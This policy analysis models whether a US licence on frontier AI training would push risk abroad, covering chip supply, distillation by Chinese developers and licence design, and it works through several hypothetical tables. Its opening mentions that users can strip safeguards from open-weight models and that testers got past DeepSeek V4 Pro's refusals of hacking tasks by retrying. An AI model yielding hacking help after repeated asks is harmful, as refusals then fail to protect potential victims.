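Open weights are also dangerous because nobody can recall them and users can remove their safeguards. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by trying again. But a criminal can download that model whether or not Washington licenses American ones, so most of this danger already exists without a licence.

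### Whether rivals could expand

Chinese developers would have trouble doing much more because they are short of chips. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the share could drop to around 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. If Chinese companies gained many new customers, they would have to serve them with some of the scarce chips they need for training.

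Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) counts dozens of Chinese developers that matter, against three American leaders. If one Chinese developer failed to take advantage of an American licence, another could, but they still draw on the same limited supply of chips. *Two Loops* (2026), from the US congressional commission USCC, describes a Chinese strategy of open models and rapid deployment, which suits a country that cannot match American spending on compute.

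While American chip controls hold, this makes an $s$ near 0.04 more plausible than one near 0.2. If the US government allowed far more chip sales to China while slowing its own developers with a licence, the higher figure would become more plausible.

### Rivals who copy would slow down too

Foreign developers also make progress by learning from American models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that are homegrown and those derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, bought training environments, help from American models and, above all, distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. The White House science adviser, Michael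 Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

A developer that copies cannot copy a model that does not exist yet. Let $G$ be the current gap in months, $D$ the delay that a licence imposes on American developers, and $c$ the share of that delay that passes on to rivals. The gap afterwards is

$$G' = G - D(1 - c)$$

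Epoch AI puts the average gap between American and rival models at seven months. If a licence delayed American models by a hypothetical six months, the lead would shrink to one month if rivals depended on nothing American, or to four if half the delay passed on to them. If all of it passed on, the lead would stay at seven months, but foreign models would arrive later than they would have without the licence, so $s$ would be negative.

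American companies and officials are trying to stop the copying. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes a White House memorandum, bills in both houses of Congress, and coordination between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) links the crackdown and export controls to a possible lag of up to nine months for Chinese models.

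If the crackdown on copying works, it will lengthen the American lead, but it will also weaken this reply to critics of licensing, because an American slowdown would delay Chinese developers less if they could not copy. With a nine-month gap and a fifth of the delay passed on to Chinese developers, a six-month American delay would leave a lead of 4.2 months, almost the same as the 4 months left with a seven-month gap and half the delay passed on.

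The effect also depends on whether the licence restricts training or release. Under a release licence, an American developer can keep training and use an unreleased model internally to build the next one, while rivals cannot distil the model through public access until it is released. A release licence could therefore widen the real capability gap between the American developer and its rivals even as their published scores converge.

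### Stein-Perlman's list of what matters

Stein-Perlman (2023) includes these issues in a longer list in *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, an essay about how much American rules would slow American companies relative to foreign ones, and how bad that would be. Stein-Perlman singles out whether the United States can apply its rules abroad and whether an American developer could effectively move to escape them. "China" in the essay can mean any foreign state, even Canada.

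Stein-Perlman thought that China was very unlikely to follow American rules voluntarily and that leading American developers were a lot safer than leading Chinese ones. Stein-Perlman tentatively concluded that the government should avoid slowing the leading American developers much. It could require developers to report incidents and large training runs, which barely slows anyone, and restrict chip exports and the sharing of weights, which slows foreign developers more than American ones. Evidence that foreign developers were further behind, or that American ones were less safe, would have changed Stein-Perlman's mind.

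Frontier developers depend on American chips, and Congress can regulate American companies' training abroad, so much of what Stein-Perlman asked about relocation has an answer. The argument for caution is now mostly about foreign rivals.

The model leaves out two points from the essay. First, the United States might repeal a licence because it was losing its lead. If Congress did so after two years, the public would lose all the later benefit, and a leakage rate for those two years would not include that loss. Second, a country can use its lead only once, so time used for caution now may not be available later, when models are more dangerous.

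Stein-Perlman also notes that a rule requiring only what leading developers already do would not slow them, but would not improve safety much either. California's SB 53 fits this description fairly well, and in the model such a rule has a low $m$ and a low $e$.

### Where the model breaks down

Adding risks together is accurate only when they are small. Suppose that American and foreign developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1.99%, and halving the American risk lowers it by almost exactly half a percentage point. If each has a 40% chance, the total risk is 64%. Halving the American risk lowers it to 52%, a fall of 12 points rather than the 20 that addition would give, because foreign developers may cause the catastrophe anyway.

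One careless developer may also account for more of the risk than all the others combined. Suppose ten developers do equal amounts of work, but one accounts for 55% of the risk and the rest for 5% each. If only the careless one leaves, it takes 55% of the risk abroad with a tenth of the work. With the other values from the first case, the loss of risk reduction is 59%, not 14%. The careless developer is also the most likely to leave, since it would find a licence hardest to get. Its departure is less worrying if it is too small to train anything very dangerous.

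No historical case gives a reliable value of $m$ for AI, because a licence would be harder to avoid without moving abroad than the stem-cell limits were, and frontier training is harder to move than Bitcoin mining. Estimates of $e$ are no better supported, because no country has licensed frontier training and compared the results.

### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the first case, where 14% is lost, and changes one input at a time. The last row changes two.

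| Input changed | Share lost at the lower value | Share lost at the higher value |
|---|---|---|
| $e$ to 0.3 or 0.8 | 17% | 12.5% |
| $m$ to 0 or 0.3 | 4% | 34% |
| $r$ to 0.5 or 2 | 4% | 34% |
| $s$ to 0 or 0.2 | 10% | 50% |
| $m$ to 0.3 and $r$ to 2 together | | 94% |

For increases of the same size, foreign rivals matter most. An increase of 0.01 in $s$ removes two percentage points of the intended reduction, and the same increase in $m$ removes one. The effectiveness of the licence hardly affects the share lost, although it determines the size of the intended reduction.

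The licence loses the most risk reduction when $m$ and $r$ are both high, because the two multiply. If hardly any work moves, the host's carelessness makes little difference. Of the inputs that an American law can change directly, $m$ is the most important, and Congress can reduce it without knowing $r$.

### How the design of the licence changes the result

Extending the licence to American companies' training abroad would bring much of the work that had escaped it back under its rules. The table shows the effect of adding this and some international agreements to the second case, where almost all the benefit was lost.

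| Change | $m$ outside the licence | $r$ | $s$ | Net reduction | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 97% |
| Licence covers foreign training and catches two-thirds of it | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 43% |
| Licence covers foreign training and catches all of it | 0 | | 0.05 | 0.25 | 17% |
| Host countries adopt an equally effective licence | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 17% |
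| Host countries do so, and rivals do not expand | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.30 | None |

Extending the licence to training done abroad is the easier of these changes, because Congress could do it on its own. It would miss secret runs and companies that had really become foreign, so catching two-thirds is a more reasonable hope than catching everything.

A licence required only for release gives developers little reason to move but removes less risk. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory testing for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). If a release licence removes a quarter of the risk, 2% of the work moves without becoming more dangerous, and $s$ is 0.02, the net reduction is about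 0.23. A training licence that removes half the risk, with the other inputs the same as in the second case, gives a net reduction of only 0.15. If the training licence also covers foreign runs, so that $m$ falls to 0.1, the net reduction rises to 0.35 and the training licence becomes the better choice.

An agreement among host countries would reduce risk by changing $r$. If the hosts' licence is as effective as the American one, work that moves carries the same risk as work that stays. Developers would also have less reason to move.

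Few countries outside the United States and China could house a frontier training run in the next few years, so an agreement with only the Gulf states, Canada, Japan and the larger European countries might cover nearly all the places an American developer could go. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's essay thought Canada was fairly likely to follow a reasonable American law if Washington tried to persuade it. A country like the Emirates, which hopes to attract developers, would want something in return for joining, and American chips are the obvious offer.

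Leaving out one capable host country would lose more risk reduction than its share of the world's data centres suggests, because the developers who most wanted to escape the rules would all go there. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects that governments will have to weigh the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmented rules. This may lead countries with similar interests to form clubs, but Lancieri also expects their differences and the high stakes to push them towards isolation.

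Stein-Perlman wrote that international coordination "mostly avoids this problem", but this is true only if the main rivals take part. A pact among host countries does not change $s$. If China adopted an equally effective licence, $s$ would become negative, because China's licence would also reduce risk that existed before. With rivals' risk at 0.4 and $e$ at 0.3, that would remove another 0.12 of risk.

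Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China would set up some sort of protocol for AI safety. He added that this was possible only because the United States was ahead. If he is right, a licence that removed much of the American lead before the two governments reached an agreement would make one harder to get. But American negotiators might find it easier to ask China for limits that their own companies already had to obey.
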